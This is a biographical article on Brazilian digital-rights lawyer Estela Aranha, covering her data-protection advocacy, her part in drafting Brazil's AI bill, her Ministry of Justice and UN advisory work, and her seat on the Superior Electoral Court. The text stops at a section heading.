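# Estela Aranha: her career in digital rights, government, the United Nations and Brazil's electoral court

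## Legal practice, the bar association and the drafting of Brazil's AI bill

Estela Aranha is a Brazilian lawyer who works on digital rights, which are people's legal rights online and in relation to data and automated systems, such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Since August 2025 she has sat on the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), Brazil's highest electoral court, whose seven judges are called ministers. She still held the seat in late November 2026, when Mendes (2026) reported in *Ministra do TSE relata ataques* that she had publicly complained about her colleagues there.

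Aranha has a law degree from the University of São Paulo, according to *Quem é a ministra do TSE que provocou cancelamento do debate* (Amantéa, 2026), a newspaper profile that lists her fields as digital law, data protection, AI and technology regulation. *Estela Aranha*, a biography from about 2024 by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), credits her with more than two decades as a lawyer. She must have started by the early 2000s, long before Brazil had a general data-protection law, so she probably spent much of her career on other work. At the time of the biography, she was also studying for a master's degree, with research at the Center for the Study of Law, Internet and Society at IDP, a law school in Brasília.

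Amantéa names one client from Aranha's years in legal practice, Lindbergh Farias, a politician of President Lula's Workers' Party (PT). According to the profile, Aranha was also a coordinator of the Brazilian Association of Jurists for Democracy in Rio de Janeiro and deputy coordinator there of the Brazilian Institute of Criminal Sciences. She belonged to Prerrogativas, a lawyers' collective founded in 2016 that opposed measures taken in the Lava Jato corruption investigation.

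### Data protection at the bar

Every practising lawyer in Brazil must belong to the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB), which has a federal council and a section in each state. Its commissions each study a field of law, publish opinions and lobby, but have no binding authority. Aranha presided over both the data-protection and privacy commission of the Rio de Janeiro section (OAB-RJ) and the federal council's special commission on data protection. Grupo Prerrogativas announced the start of the Rio commission on 25 October, almost certainly in 2019, with Aranha as president and Samara Castro as vice-president.

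The commission dealt with the LGPD, Brazil's general data-protection law, which did not yet apply. The law dates from 14 August 2018, and Congress gave organisations until August 2020 to prepare. To use someone's personal data, an organisation needs one of the legal grounds in the law, such as consent or the performance of a contract. The person can ask to see the data, have errors corrected and in some cases have the data deleted.

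When the pandemic came, companies asked for more time. On 3 April 2020 the Senate voted to delay the law as part of Bill 1.179/20, an emergency package on private law. Civil-society organisations feared that a delay would leave the government free to use people's data however it liked after the emergency. Aranha, interviewed as president of the Rio commission by the legal news channel TV Migalhas, said the postponement worried her and proposed delaying only the sanctions. Companies that were not ready would have avoided the regulator's fines for a while, but their customers would still have had rights under the law and could have gone to court to enforce them.

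A provisional measure from the government postponed the start of the law to May 2021. That date stood for a few months, but Congress did not keep it. The LGPD took effect in September 2020 and its sanctions in August 2021, roughly the split Aranha had argued for. Others had wanted it too, and it would be an overstatement to credit her interview with the outcome.

She continued to work on the subject after leaving her bar association posts. In August 2023, by then an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, she was among the invited speakers at a Senate hearing for the law's fifth anniversary (Senado Federal, *3ª Reunião da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital*, 2023).

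### The Senate's commission of jurists

At the start of 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it, one of which the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had already approved. On 17 February the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists, a temporary group of legal experts, to draft a single text to replace all three. Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the chair's closing speech, sets out the commission's mandate and membership. The chair was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice who later served with Aranha on the electoral court. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was rapporteur, responsible for putting the report together. Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião* (2022), the agenda for the final meeting, lists Aranha among the sixteen other members.

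Several of the sixteen came from data protection, as she did. Danilo Doneda had helped to write the LGPD. Bruno Bioni co-founded Data Privacy Brazil and, according to the OECD's *Bruno Bioni*, also sat on the national data-protection council. This background probably explains much of the draft, which starts from the rights of the people a system affects.

The commission first met on 30 March 2022 and held public hearings in April and May, where more than fifty experts spoke on topics from regulatory models to bias and discrimination. It also held an international seminar and received over a hundred written submissions from companies, public bodies, academics and civil society. On 18 May the members split into five subgroups: concepts and principles; rights and governance; risk classes and impact assessment; innovation; and supervision. Each subgroup proposed chapters of the draft.

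They approved the report on 1 December in a 49-minute meeting, and nobody asked to speak against it. They handed it to Pacheco on 6 December, two days after Doneda died. The Senate printed the report in a supplement of more than 900 pages to its official journal, and clerks attached it to the three older bills (Senado Federal, 2022).

The best evidence of Aranha's contribution is the transcript of the 1 December meeting, Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna* (2022). At the meeting, Schertel Mendes thanked Aranha by name as one of seven members who had been especially active in the discussions, the drafting and the comments. She separately thanked the five subgroup coordinators for producing chapters, and Aranha was not one of them. Aranha did not speak at the meeting. Schertel Mendes also insisted that the report was a collective work, not her own, and that the members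 had reached it unanimously. It is fair to say that Aranha took an active part and put her name to the whole report, but no particular article can be attributed to her on this evidence, and the same is true of most of her colleagues.

### How the draft would handle a refused loan

Schertel Mendes described the draft as resting on three pillars: rights for affected people, a grading of risk, and governance duties for companies. It also includes rules on liability and supervision. Suppose, for example, that a woman applies to her bank for a personal loan and is turned down by software the bank bought from a firm that builds credit-scoring systems.

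In the draft, the scoring firm is the "supplier", because it developed the system and put it on the market. The bank is the "operator", because it uses the system in its business. The drafters avoided "user", the term for the bank's role in other countries' texts, because Brazilians would take it to mean the customer. Both companies count as AI agents and have obligations.

Before the scoring firm sells anything, it has to work out which risk class its system belongs to. It begins with the uses that the draft puts under "excessive risk" and forbids outright. There are only three:

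- subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their own health or safety;
- systems that exploit the weaknesses of a specific group, such as children or disabled people, to the same effect;
- "social scoring", in which a public authority ranks people by their behaviour or personality with a universal score.

The ban on the last of these covers public authorities and general-purpose scores, not a bank's credit score, so the firm may go ahead. Next it checks the list of high-risk uses. Credit assessment is on it, along with recruitment, access to education, medical diagnosis, the administration of justice, border control and several more. The list is exhaustive, so a company can see whether its product is there, though an authority may update the list later.

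The duties of transparency and sound data management apply to every system. Because this one is high-risk, the companies must also keep technical documentation, log the system's operation automatically, test its reliability, check the data for discriminatory bias, assign an inclusive team to the design and take technical steps to make the results explainable. High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of the harm the system might do, which goes to the supervising authority. If the lender were a public body, it would also have to hold public consultations beforehand and publish its assessments.

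Under the draft, anyone affected by an AI system has rights, whatever its risk class. The bank should have told the woman beforehand that she was dealing with one. She can ask why she was refused, contest the refusal, and demand the correction of unlawful bias. She can also ask for a human to take part in the decision, though this right depends on the context and the state of the technology. The draft still goes further than the LGPD, which already let her request a review of a fully automated credit decision but did not guarantee that a person would carry it out.

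If the refusal was discriminatory and cost her money, she could claim the full sum from either company under Brazil's consumer code, which the draft leaves in place and which already makes liability strict. The draft's own liability rules therefore matter little in her case. They would do more for someone outside a consumer relationship, such as a job applicant whom a screening program rejects. For high-risk systems the draft has strict liability, so a claimant must show the damage and its cause but not that anyone was careless, and each company pays according to its part in the harm. For lower-risk systems the law would presume fault, and the company would have to prove otherwise.

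The executive branch would designate a supervisory authority to receive the impact assessments, monitor high-risk systems and impose penalties. Companies would have to report serious incidents to this authority. The jurists did not say which body it should be.

### Objections, and the bill's path through Congress

Critics often complained that the draft was too European. A commentary carried by RedeGN in 2023 described it as strongly inspired by the EU's AI Act, which was itself under criticism at the time, and business critics worried that it would burden a young industry with paperwork. The jurists were fairly open about the resemblance. Commission member Juliano Maranhão told the December meeting that they had followed international experience and best practice, and Schertel Mendes said that all the proposals then under discussion around the world used risk grading.

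They replied to the criticism about cost that duties rise with risk, so most systems would face few of them, and that a closed list gives companies legal certainty. The draft also allows regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under the authority's supervision. It differs from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no comparable set of rights for affected individuals. Those rights are the Brazilian draft's first pillar. The defence seems stronger against the charge of imitation than against the one about cost, because nobody could measure the cost before the law applied.

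The commission also faced pressure from the opposite side, as many of the written submissions called for outright bans on certain uses. It did not ban police use of real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, but made it conditional on a separate federal law with detailed safeguards.

Pacheco introduced the draft under his own name in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023, the AI bill. IDP's *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* described it as a way to reduce discrimination, opacity and inaccuracy by guaranteeing rights. In August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it alongside the other AI proposals, and Senator Eduardo Gomes wrote the committee's report. The full Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. The amendments removed social networks' recommendation systems from the proposed high-risk list, added payment for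 copyright holders whose works train AI models, and made the national data-protection authority responsible for coordinating supervision. The loan example describes the text that Aranha and her colleagues signed in 2022 and would need checking against the Senate's version.

Since then the bill has been with the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the deputies were still writing their text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any change the deputies make sends the bill back to the senators, so there is a practical reason to seek agreement. By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), the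 latest report on the timetable. A separate consumer bill shares some of the same ideas. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June, with a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for algorithmic discrimination.

The IAPP also lists Aranha as a member of a second commission of jurists, which the Senate set up in 2023 to update the Civil Code, the general law on contracts, property, family and inheritance. This commission's draft was also a collective work, delivered in April 2024 and now before the Senate as Bill 4/2025. It adds a new book on digital civil law, under which people could ask search engines to remove certain personal information from their results, and heirs could inherit digital assets. Anyone who wanted to create an AI image of a real person would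 need that person's prior consent, or the family's if the person had died.

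## The Ministry of Justice: online platforms and a new Secretariat of Digital Rights

Flávio Dino took charge of Brazil's Ministry of Justice on 2 January 2023, at the start of President Lula's new term. The news site Cleber Toledo, reporting on the ceremony, listed Aranha among his team as the lawyer who would coordinate digital rights. The ministry had no digital rights department yet. As a special adviser to the minister, she had to work with departments that other people ran.

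On 30 October 2023 the government created the Secretariat of Digital Rights (Sedigi) by Decree 11.759, and Aranha became its secretary. She had joined the UN advisory body on AI the same month. Amantéa calls the department the National Secretariat, but its name did not include "National" until July 2025. Her IAPP biography still gives her earlier title, special adviser.

Sedigi had a broad remit but little power. The secretary was to advise the minister on defending rights online, promote support for victims of digital crime, propose changes to the law and represent the ministry in Brazil and abroad. She could not fine a company or order it to remove a post. The decree provided for four positions, but the secretariat had no assigned staff and no office until March 2024, according to its own later report, the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Relatório de Gestão 2024*. The report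 comes from Aranha's successor, who had some reason to stress how little she inherited. Still, it suggests that Aranha did most of her work at the ministry as an adviser, before she became secretary.

Dino left for the Supreme Court, and Ricardo Lewandowski, a retired justice of that court, replaced him on 1 February 2024. Congresso em Foco reported that Lewandowski was bringing in people he trusted. The senior staff he announced that day included Lílian Cintra de Melo, as a special adviser, but not Aranha. Cintra de Melo had worked for him at the Supreme Court from 2021 to 2023, according to her official CV (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública, *Currículo*), and she took over Sedigi on 8 March. Aranha had therefore left by then, most likely because the new minister wanted his own team. It is unclear exactly when she left or whether she resigned.

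### The school attacks of April 2023

The best-documented episode of her time at the ministry began with two attacks on schools. On 27 March 2023 an attacker stabbed three teachers and a pupil at a state school in São Paulo, and one of the teachers died. On 5 April a man with a hatchet killed four children at a preschool in the southern city of Blumenau. The children were four to seven years old, according to South China Morning Post's *Brazil clamps down on social media after ‘epidemic’ of school attacks*.

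Threats of more attacks then spread on social networks, many of them for 20 April, the anniversary of the 1999 Columbine school shooting in the United States. Aranha described those weeks a year later in an interview with Mier (2024), published in *Brazilian lawyer exposes deceit at heart of “Twitter Files”*, an article on a left-wing website that firmly supported her. She said that neo-Nazi groups were contacting children online and urging them to attack their classmates, and that in some cities only a fifth of pupils were going to school.

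The ministry responded with Operation Safe School, which it ran with the state authorities. The ministry's cyber laboratory monitored social networks, and the public could report threats through an online channel. Aranha said she helped coordinate the operation along with other departments and the Federal Police. Early on, the ministry asked Twitter to remove 270 accounts that were spreading hashtags linked to school attacks (Gandra, 2023).

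On 10 April officials met Meta, Google, TikTok, Kwai and Twitter in Brasília. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, had announced that Aranha would lead the meeting. The ministry asked the companies to look for harmful posts themselves instead of waiting for complaints, to investigate this content, to check what their algorithms were recommending, and to respond better to the police. Dino said afterwards that people who searched for news of the attacks were being shown violent videos, and that the companies were making money from it. He said most of the companies had been receptive, but not enough for an emergency, and he threatened a Federal Police inquiry into any that failed to meet their legal duties.

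Twitter refused. Its lawyer argued that an account with the name and photo of a school killer did not break the company's rules or amount to the crime of glorifying crime, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*. Aranha remembered telling the company's representative that these were fake profiles in the names of real killers, with videos that combined footage of massacres and songs threatening children. The centre asked Twitter to comment and received no reply.

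Soon after the refusal was reported, a hashtag accusing Twitter of supporting massacres was trending on the platform. The next day federal prosecutors demanded information about Twitter's moderation, LatinNews' *BRAZIL* (2023) reported. By 13 April the company had given way, deleting around 100 posts and opening a direct channel to the ministry for urgent cases, according to The Brazilian Report (2023).

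Twitter did not attend a Senate hearing on 19 April but sent a letter, which is printed in Senado Federal's *Resultado da 8ª Reunião Extraordinária da CSP* (2023). In it, Twitter assured the senators that it was cooperating and complying with removal requests, and cited its policy of removing every account that glorified the perpetrators of violent attacks. Either that policy was already in force on 10 April and the lawyer's argument contradicted it, or Twitter changed its rules within the next nine days, as Aranha remembered.

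### What the ministry's order required

While Twitter was still changing its position, Dino signed an order on the duties of social networks. It took effect on 13 April and covered content that encouraged attacks on schools or glorified these attacks and their perpetrators. The order, Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP nº 351, de 12 de abril de 2023* (2023), divides the work between two departments of the ministry.

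The public security secretariat was to coordinate the handover of data that could identify the users behind accounts like those Aranha had complained about. It was also to tell platforms to block new accounts from the same internet addresses during the operation. It would keep a database of illegal images and links, each of which could be given a digital fingerprint so that other networks could find and remove copies automatically.

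The consumer secretariat, Senacon, was to open proceedings against platforms that might have failed in their duty of care, and to make them assess the risks their systems created, including the risk that a recommendation algorithm would spread violent content to children. The factors they had to consider, from recommendation systems to fake accounts, closely follow a list in the EU's Digital Services Act. On the day the order took effect, Senacon opened a preliminary inquiry and gave the platforms 72 hours to report what they had done.

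The published order sets no deadline for removing content and no fine, and it leaves penalties to administrative or court proceedings under existing law. Some press coverage made it sound stricter. Congresso em Foco wrote that companies would have to take content down immediately when the authorities asked.

Under Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, a platform was liable for what a user posted only if the platform ignored a court order to remove the post. A minister cannot change a law passed by Congress, so the ministry relied on the consumer code instead. It reasoned that a social network provides a service, that the code requires services to be reasonably safe, and that the network chooses what each user sees. By this reasoning, a platform could be held responsible for its own conduct, meaning its design, recommendations and enforcement of its own rules, even where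 it was not liable for the post itself.

The argument is fairly convincing for a video that an algorithm pushes to a teenager. It is weaker for an account that merely exists on the site, where the complaint is about what the user posted. The Brazilian Report considered the aim legitimate but objected that the government had acted alone on a question before both Congress and the Supreme Court, and had given itself the power to punish companies for what their users did. Senator Eduardo Girão proposed that Congress suspend the order, but his proposal was still waiting for a rapporteur in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Decreto Legislativo n° 132, de 2023* (2023). The consumer lawyer Flávia Lefèvre told Itabira Online that she supported the order because the content was unmistakably illegal.

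Only Dino signed the order. Aranha led the ministry's policy on platforms and took part in the talks just before it, so she may well have contributed to the text, but that is an inference.

The ministry published figures for the ten days after the Blumenau attack, which a senator read out at the 19 April hearing (the transcript is in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023)):

| Measure | Number |
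|---|---|
| People arrested, or detained as minors | 225 |
| Adults and adolescents summoned to give statements | 694 |
| Searches and seizures | 155 |
| Cases under investigation | 1,224 |
| Profiles taken down by platforms | 756 |
| Reports from the public | 7,473 |

The order was in force for only the last few of those days, so it could have caused only some of the removals. The rest presumably resulted from the ministry's requests, public pressure and the platforms' own moderation. Aranha later said there had been 360 arrests. She also said that the vast majority of those seriously preparing attacks belonged to clandestine neo-Nazi groups, a claim that can't be checked against the published figures.

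### The platform-liability bill

The ministry's order covered only one kind of content. For other content, the government looked to Bill 2630/2020, usually called the fake news bill. Senator Alessandro Vieira had introduced the bill, and the Senate had passed it in June 2020 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

The bill applied to services with more than two million users, including foreign ones. Alegre, Moraes and Barros summarise its main duties in *Lei das fake news, ataques em escolas no Brasil*. Platforms would have to identify their users, disclose who was behind paid content and how far it had spread, explain how they ranked and filtered posts, and follow clear rules on moderation. They could be held responsible if they did nothing about false or criminal content. By April 2023 the Chamber's rapporteur, Orlando Silva, had added a duty of care and liability for harm caused by paid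 posts.

The government mainly argued that the law gave platforms little incentive to remove dangerous posts. Its secretary for digital policies, João Brant, told the Supreme Court at a hearing in 2023 that under the existing law the networks were "not obliged to act", according to the Government of Brazil's *Brazil asks for more accountability from digital platforms* (2023). A company that left a dangerous post up risked nothing until a judge intervened, and by then the post might have reached millions of people. Supporters of the bill could point to Twitter's first response to the school threats as an example.

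Opponents worried that companies would remove lawful speech to be safe if they could be punished for leaving a post up but not for taking it down. Conservative and evangelical deputies feared censorship of political and religious views. In its letter to the Senate, Twitter accepted the need for a law but asked for a definition of illicit content, and warned that adding subjects such as digital advertising would delay more urgent ones. The request for a definition was reasonable, because even the ministry's narrow order had covered "harmful" content as well as illegal content without defining the difference.

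Aranha's personal position on the bill is harder to document than her government's, but she explained her general view in the interview with Mier. In the United States, she argued, free expression ranks above most other rights, while in Brazil, as in Europe, it is one of several essential rights that courts weigh against each other. Brazilian law already bans threats, racist insults and the promotion of Nazism, so a platform that removes them is only following the law. This argument is a good answer to people who judge Brazil by American rules, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about over-removal, because the hard cases are posts that no court has found illegal.

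The Chamber voted to fast-track the bill on 25 April 2023 and scheduled the final vote for 2 May. Google's search page in Brazil linked to the company's criticism of the bill, and Senacon ordered Google to label the message as advertising. Silva did not have the votes, so he asked for a postponement, and the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, took the bill off the agenda. In April 2024 Lira announced that a working group would start again on a new text.

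Aranha had left the ministry by then, but she still argued about platforms in public. That month the American writer Michael Shellenberger published emails from inside Twitter and claimed they showed Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, threatening the company's Brazilian lawyer with criminal charges. Aranha recognised the case and pointed out that the charge had come from São Paulo prosecutors, after Twitter refused to hand over data on a leader of a drug-trafficking gang. Shellenberger apologised and admitted he had no evidence for his claim about Moraes.

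In June 2025 the Supreme Court made part of the change the bill had proposed. It ruled that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, which expanded the cases in which platforms must act without a court order.

### The data-protection council

The data-protection council (CNPD) advises the national data-protection authority. It can propose guidelines for national policy, suggest actions to the authority, publish studies and annual assessments, and hold public hearings. It cannot make binding rules, investigate companies or fine them. Its 23 members come from the federal government, Congress, the courts, business, trade unions, universities and civil society.

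Another decree of 30 October 2023 gave the Ministry of Justice the council's presidency, which Cintra de Melo later held as head of Sedigi. It is uncertain which seat Aranha occupied or for how long, and the ministry's report does not name her. If she held the presidency during her months as secretary, she had almost no work to oversee. The authority had sent Lula its shortlists for the new civil-society members in July 2023, but he did not appoint them until June 2024, by which time the council had been at a standstill for more than a year.

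### The secretariat under Cintra de Melo

Cintra de Melo started with a team of four and made protecting children online her first priority, because she thought people could most easily agree on it. She restarted the council, and in June 2025 it delivered more than 800 pages of proposals for a national data-protection policy. A decree the following month gave the secretariat two directorates and responsibility for age ratings, and its staff grew to 45. The secretariat also coordinated the government's work on a law to protect children online, which Brazil adopted in September 2025. Cintra de Melo left the post in 2026, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *Lílian Cintra de Melo*.

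## The UN advisory body on AI and her work as a presidential adviser

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023, four days before the Brazilian government created Sedigi. He had first proposed such a body in 2020, in his plan for international cooperation on digital technology. It had about a year to make non-binding recommendations on how countries should govern AI together.

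The UN had invited nominations that summer and received more than 2,000. It wanted a mix of regions and professions, and a balance of men and women. The UN's announcement, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), lists 39 people, including Guterres's technology envoy. Aranha is the only Brazilian and one of four members from Latin America and the Caribbean. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* confirms her membership and includes a short biography.

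The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Other members worked for OpenAI, Microsoft and Sony, and several were government officials like Aranha. Another member, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival.

The advisory body's members all served in a personal capacity, so Aranha did not represent Brazil. But the UN identified her by her government job, and she was working on the same subject for the ministry. Anyone in this position would find it hard to keep the two roles entirely separate.

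### Her case for governing AI through rights

On the morning of the announcement, Aranha spoke at a Senate hearing on the AI bill. She told the senators that the UN would launch an advisory committee early that afternoon, and that it might eventually lead to a global governance organisation. She did not mention that she would be a member. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023) contains her speech.

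Aranha said that governments had mostly held back from regulating the first wave of digital technology, and that countries around the world now wanted rules for AI to avoid repeating this. Nearly everyone already agreed on principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, she said, but it was difficult to turn them into obligations for the people who build and use AI. She wanted a general law to guarantee fundamental rights, with more detailed rules for each sector and some room for self-regulation.

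She mainly defended the commission of jurists' decision to add a list of rights to the risk rules. She argued that the EU could leave these rights out of its AI law because its data-protection law already gave people some of them, including human review of automated decisions. Brazil lacked some of these protections, so its AI bill had to create them. Her comparison fitted the European Commission's original proposal, but the final EU law, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.

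Aranha derived each right in the bill from an older one. She based the right to an explanation on due process, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. She based protection from algorithmic discrimination on equality. She thought machine learning itself tends to produce bias unless someone corrects for it.

She also argued for a right to "reasonable inference". A machine-learning system estimates probabilities from data about many people. The estimate can be unfair to one of them if the data are unsuitable, the method is inaccurate or the system ignores that person's circumstances.

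Her main example was work managed by an algorithm. She said that when software sets people's pay and decides who can start work and who is dismissed, it has practically become the employment contract. Workers should therefore know how much they will get for a job, even if they are not formally employees.

Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition and consumer law, had already raised the most serious objection to this approach. She said the bill justified its new rights by the risks of AI, but gave people the same rights whatever the risk and did not explain how to adapt them. People would have the same rights over a bookshop's recommendation system as over a bank's credit software.

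Aranha replied that rights are general and do not depend on the level of risk, but that how much a company must do to respect them should match the system's effect on people. This answered the point of principle, but she did not suggest the guidance that Mattiuzzo had asked for in the bill. The Senate later moved towards Mattiuzzo's position. In the version it passed in December 2024, the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review apply only to high-risk systems.

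Aranha gave priority to harms that AI was already causing, especially discrimination and unexplained decisions. She mentioned the most advanced systems only briefly, when describing the UK's upcoming summit on "frontier" AI. She said these systems could endanger public security and national defence, and called such risks more serious, but then turned to human rights. She is not known to have commented publicly on AI escaping human control or threatening human survival.

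Guterres had a similar emphasis at the launch. In remarks published by Trinity College Dublin, he declined to go into "doomsday scenarios" and warned that malicious use of AI could undermine trust in institutions and threaten democracy.

Aranha said less about the interests of developing countries. She had just returned from a meeting in Chile on AI ethics in Latin America and the Caribbean, and she expected international standards to emerge because every country wanted them. But she pointed out that courts in different countries interpret the same principles, such as free expression, differently. This suggests that she wanted Brazil to help write the standards and then adapt them to its own law, though she did not say so directly.

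### What the advisory body proposed

The advisory body published an interim report in December 2023 and asked for comments. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UNU-CPR, the United Nations University's policy research centre, coordinated research for the members. More than 2,000 people took part in the consultations.

Some digital-rights organisations wanted the members to change their emphasis. APC, an international network, said any new arrangements should centre on human rights, above all those of women and marginalised groups. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American organisation, objected to treating risks as either purely technical or purely human, because a system also reflects the inequalities and world views behind its data. Aranha had made a related point in the Senate, saying the law should regulate AI's effects on society and people's rights, not the technology itself.

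The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. The members had looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI outside the UN. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none. Many of the report's seven proposals were ways to bring those countries in:

| Proposal | What it would do | Outcome by 2026 |
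|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts would regularly assess what AI can do and what risks it brings | Adopted in 2025 |
| Policy dialogue | Governments and others would meet twice a year to compare their approaches | Adopted in 2025, with one meeting a year |
| Standards exchange | Standards organisations, companies and others would keep a register of technical standards and look for gaps | Not adopted as proposed; standards organisations run a shared database |
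| Capacity development network | Linked centres would offer training, computing power and data to researchers and officials | Not adopted with the panel and dialogue |
| Global fund for AI | Donors would help poorer countries pay for computing power, data and training | Not adopted; governments asked the UN to study voluntary funding |
| Global AI data framework | Countries would agree on common principles for the data that train AI | Not adopted; a UN working group discusses data governance more broadly |
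| AI office | A small team in the UN Secretariat would coordinate this work | Not adopted; the UN has an office for digital technology in general |

The members also considered an international AI agency with the power to monitor countries and enforce rules. They decided not to recommend one, but said governments might need it if the risks became more serious.

They described the report as a majority consensus and did not expect any member to endorse every point. Aranha's membership therefore implies that she broadly agreed with it, but not that she wrote or supported any particular proposal. She does not appear to have published an account of the discussions. The UN's recording of the August press briefing on the recommendations, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), lists Artigas and two other members as the speakers.

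### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

Three days after the report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. The UN General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They do not cover military uses and are not supposed to tell governments which policies to choose. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

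The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can exchange ideas there but cannot adopt binding rules. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI* welcomed the plan for the Dialogue as necessary and timely, because few institutions other than the UN have the political legitimacy to bring these groups together. It also raised the problem of who would take part. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an organisation of developing countries, proposed using the panel and the Dialogue to coordinate the growing number of separate AI summits and initiatives.

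Two days after the Dialogue, Data Privacy Brasil held a session in Geneva. In the programme, ITU's *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights* (2026), the organisers wrote that the panel, the Dialogue and the AI summits were still looking for effective ways to put governance into practice. They added that less attention had gone to human rights, inclusion and digital harms, which were the issues Aranha had stressed most.

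Developing countries have also gained less than the report proposed. Governments adopted the two proposals that consist mainly of meetings and reports, but did not agree to the global fund that would have paid for computing power in poorer countries. In February 2026, Guterres was still asking for $3 billion to start such a fund.

### The "Twitter Files Brazil" dispute

In April 2024, Aranha challenged "Twitter Files Brazil", posts by Michael Shellenberger. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, had directed his followers to the posts and demanded that Moraes be removed from office, according to IJNet's *How the "Twitter Files" spread disinformation on Brazil's Supreme Court*.

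The newspaper O Globo reached the same conclusion as Aranha about the supposed threat to Twitter's lawyer, a claim Shellenberger later withdrew. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a note by users of the platform that links to the newspaper's 10 April report.

Shellenberger did not withdraw his other accusations. On 7 May, he told a US congressional hearing that Moraes had illegally demanded private information about people who used certain hashtags, had demanded the removal of journalists and politicians from social media, and was inventing new laws on his own (Shellenberger, 2024, *Written Testimony of Michael Shellenberger*).

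In her interview with Mier, Aranha had defended Moraes's orders as lawful. She explained that Brazilian judges have a general precautionary power, which lets them order measures that no statute lists when needed to prevent harm. The power exists, but Moraes's critics dispute how far it goes, so citing it does not settle whether each of his orders was legal.

She also said that Shellenberger had deliberately mixed up separate cases to help the far right. He called the mix-up a mistake, and she gave no direct evidence of his intentions.

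### Adviser to President Lula

Aranha then worked for President Lula as a special adviser on AI and international relations, according to Amantéa. VEJA's *Ministra do TSE que proibiu púlpito vazio na Globo atuou com Dino* (2026) also calls her a former adviser to the presidency. It is unclear when she started, but Mier introduced her in April 2024 only as a former secretary, so she may not have had the post yet. She had left by February 2025, so she held it for about a year at most.

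She was in the post by 3 December 2024, when the Senate's human rights committee held a hearing on AI. The chair, Senator Paulo Paim, introduced her as a special adviser to the presidency and a member of the UN advisory body, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Aranha had not yet arrived when the hearing began, so Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, spoke first. Guedes praised the AI bill for combining risk rules with rights, much as Aranha had in 2023. But she complained that lobbying by big technology companies and industry was weakening the bill, and that fundamental rights received less attention in each new version.

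The Senate passed the bill a week later. Aranha may have worked on the government's position, but there is no clear public record of this or of any other AI or platform policy she produced as a presidential adviser. Brazil chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2024 and hosted its leaders in November, so she probably spent some time on diplomacy. Advisers' work often stays private, and this is the least documented of her government posts.

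In February 2025 she moved to the Superior Electoral Court, at first as an adviser in the office of its president.

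## Judge on the electoral court: deepfakes and the cancelled presidential debate

Aranha became a judge about six months after she joined the court's staff. Brazil has no career electoral judges, so the Superior Electoral Court's seven members are appointed for short terms. Three are Supreme Court justices, two come from the Superior Court of Justice, and two are lawyers. The constitution requires the lawyers to have notable legal knowledge and good moral character. For each lawyer's seat, the Supreme Court votes on a list of three names, and the president picks one. *The TSE jurist ministers*, by Crespo, Peixoto and Leal, examines the lists that presidents received between 2008 and 2018.

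The lawyers serve for two years and may have one further term. The usual argument for including them is that they know elections from the side of the parties and candidates, as career judges rarely do. The obvious drawback is that a president who means to run again chooses two of the judges who will hear disputes about his campaign. Even some Supreme Court justices are uneasy about the arrangement, according to the legal study *Advogado-juiz no TSE compromete a Justiça Eleitoral?*

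Lula appointed Aranha in July 2025 and she took office in August, so her first term runs until August 2027. Amantéa reports that Dino, by then a Supreme Court justice, and Edinho Silva, the PT's president, had supported her for the list. She is a full member of the court, although some coverage has called her a substitute. In the 2026 presidential race she was the rapporteur for the registration of Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's candidacy, and she ruled on complaints involving both him and Lula, whose main opponent he was.

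### A right to authenticity

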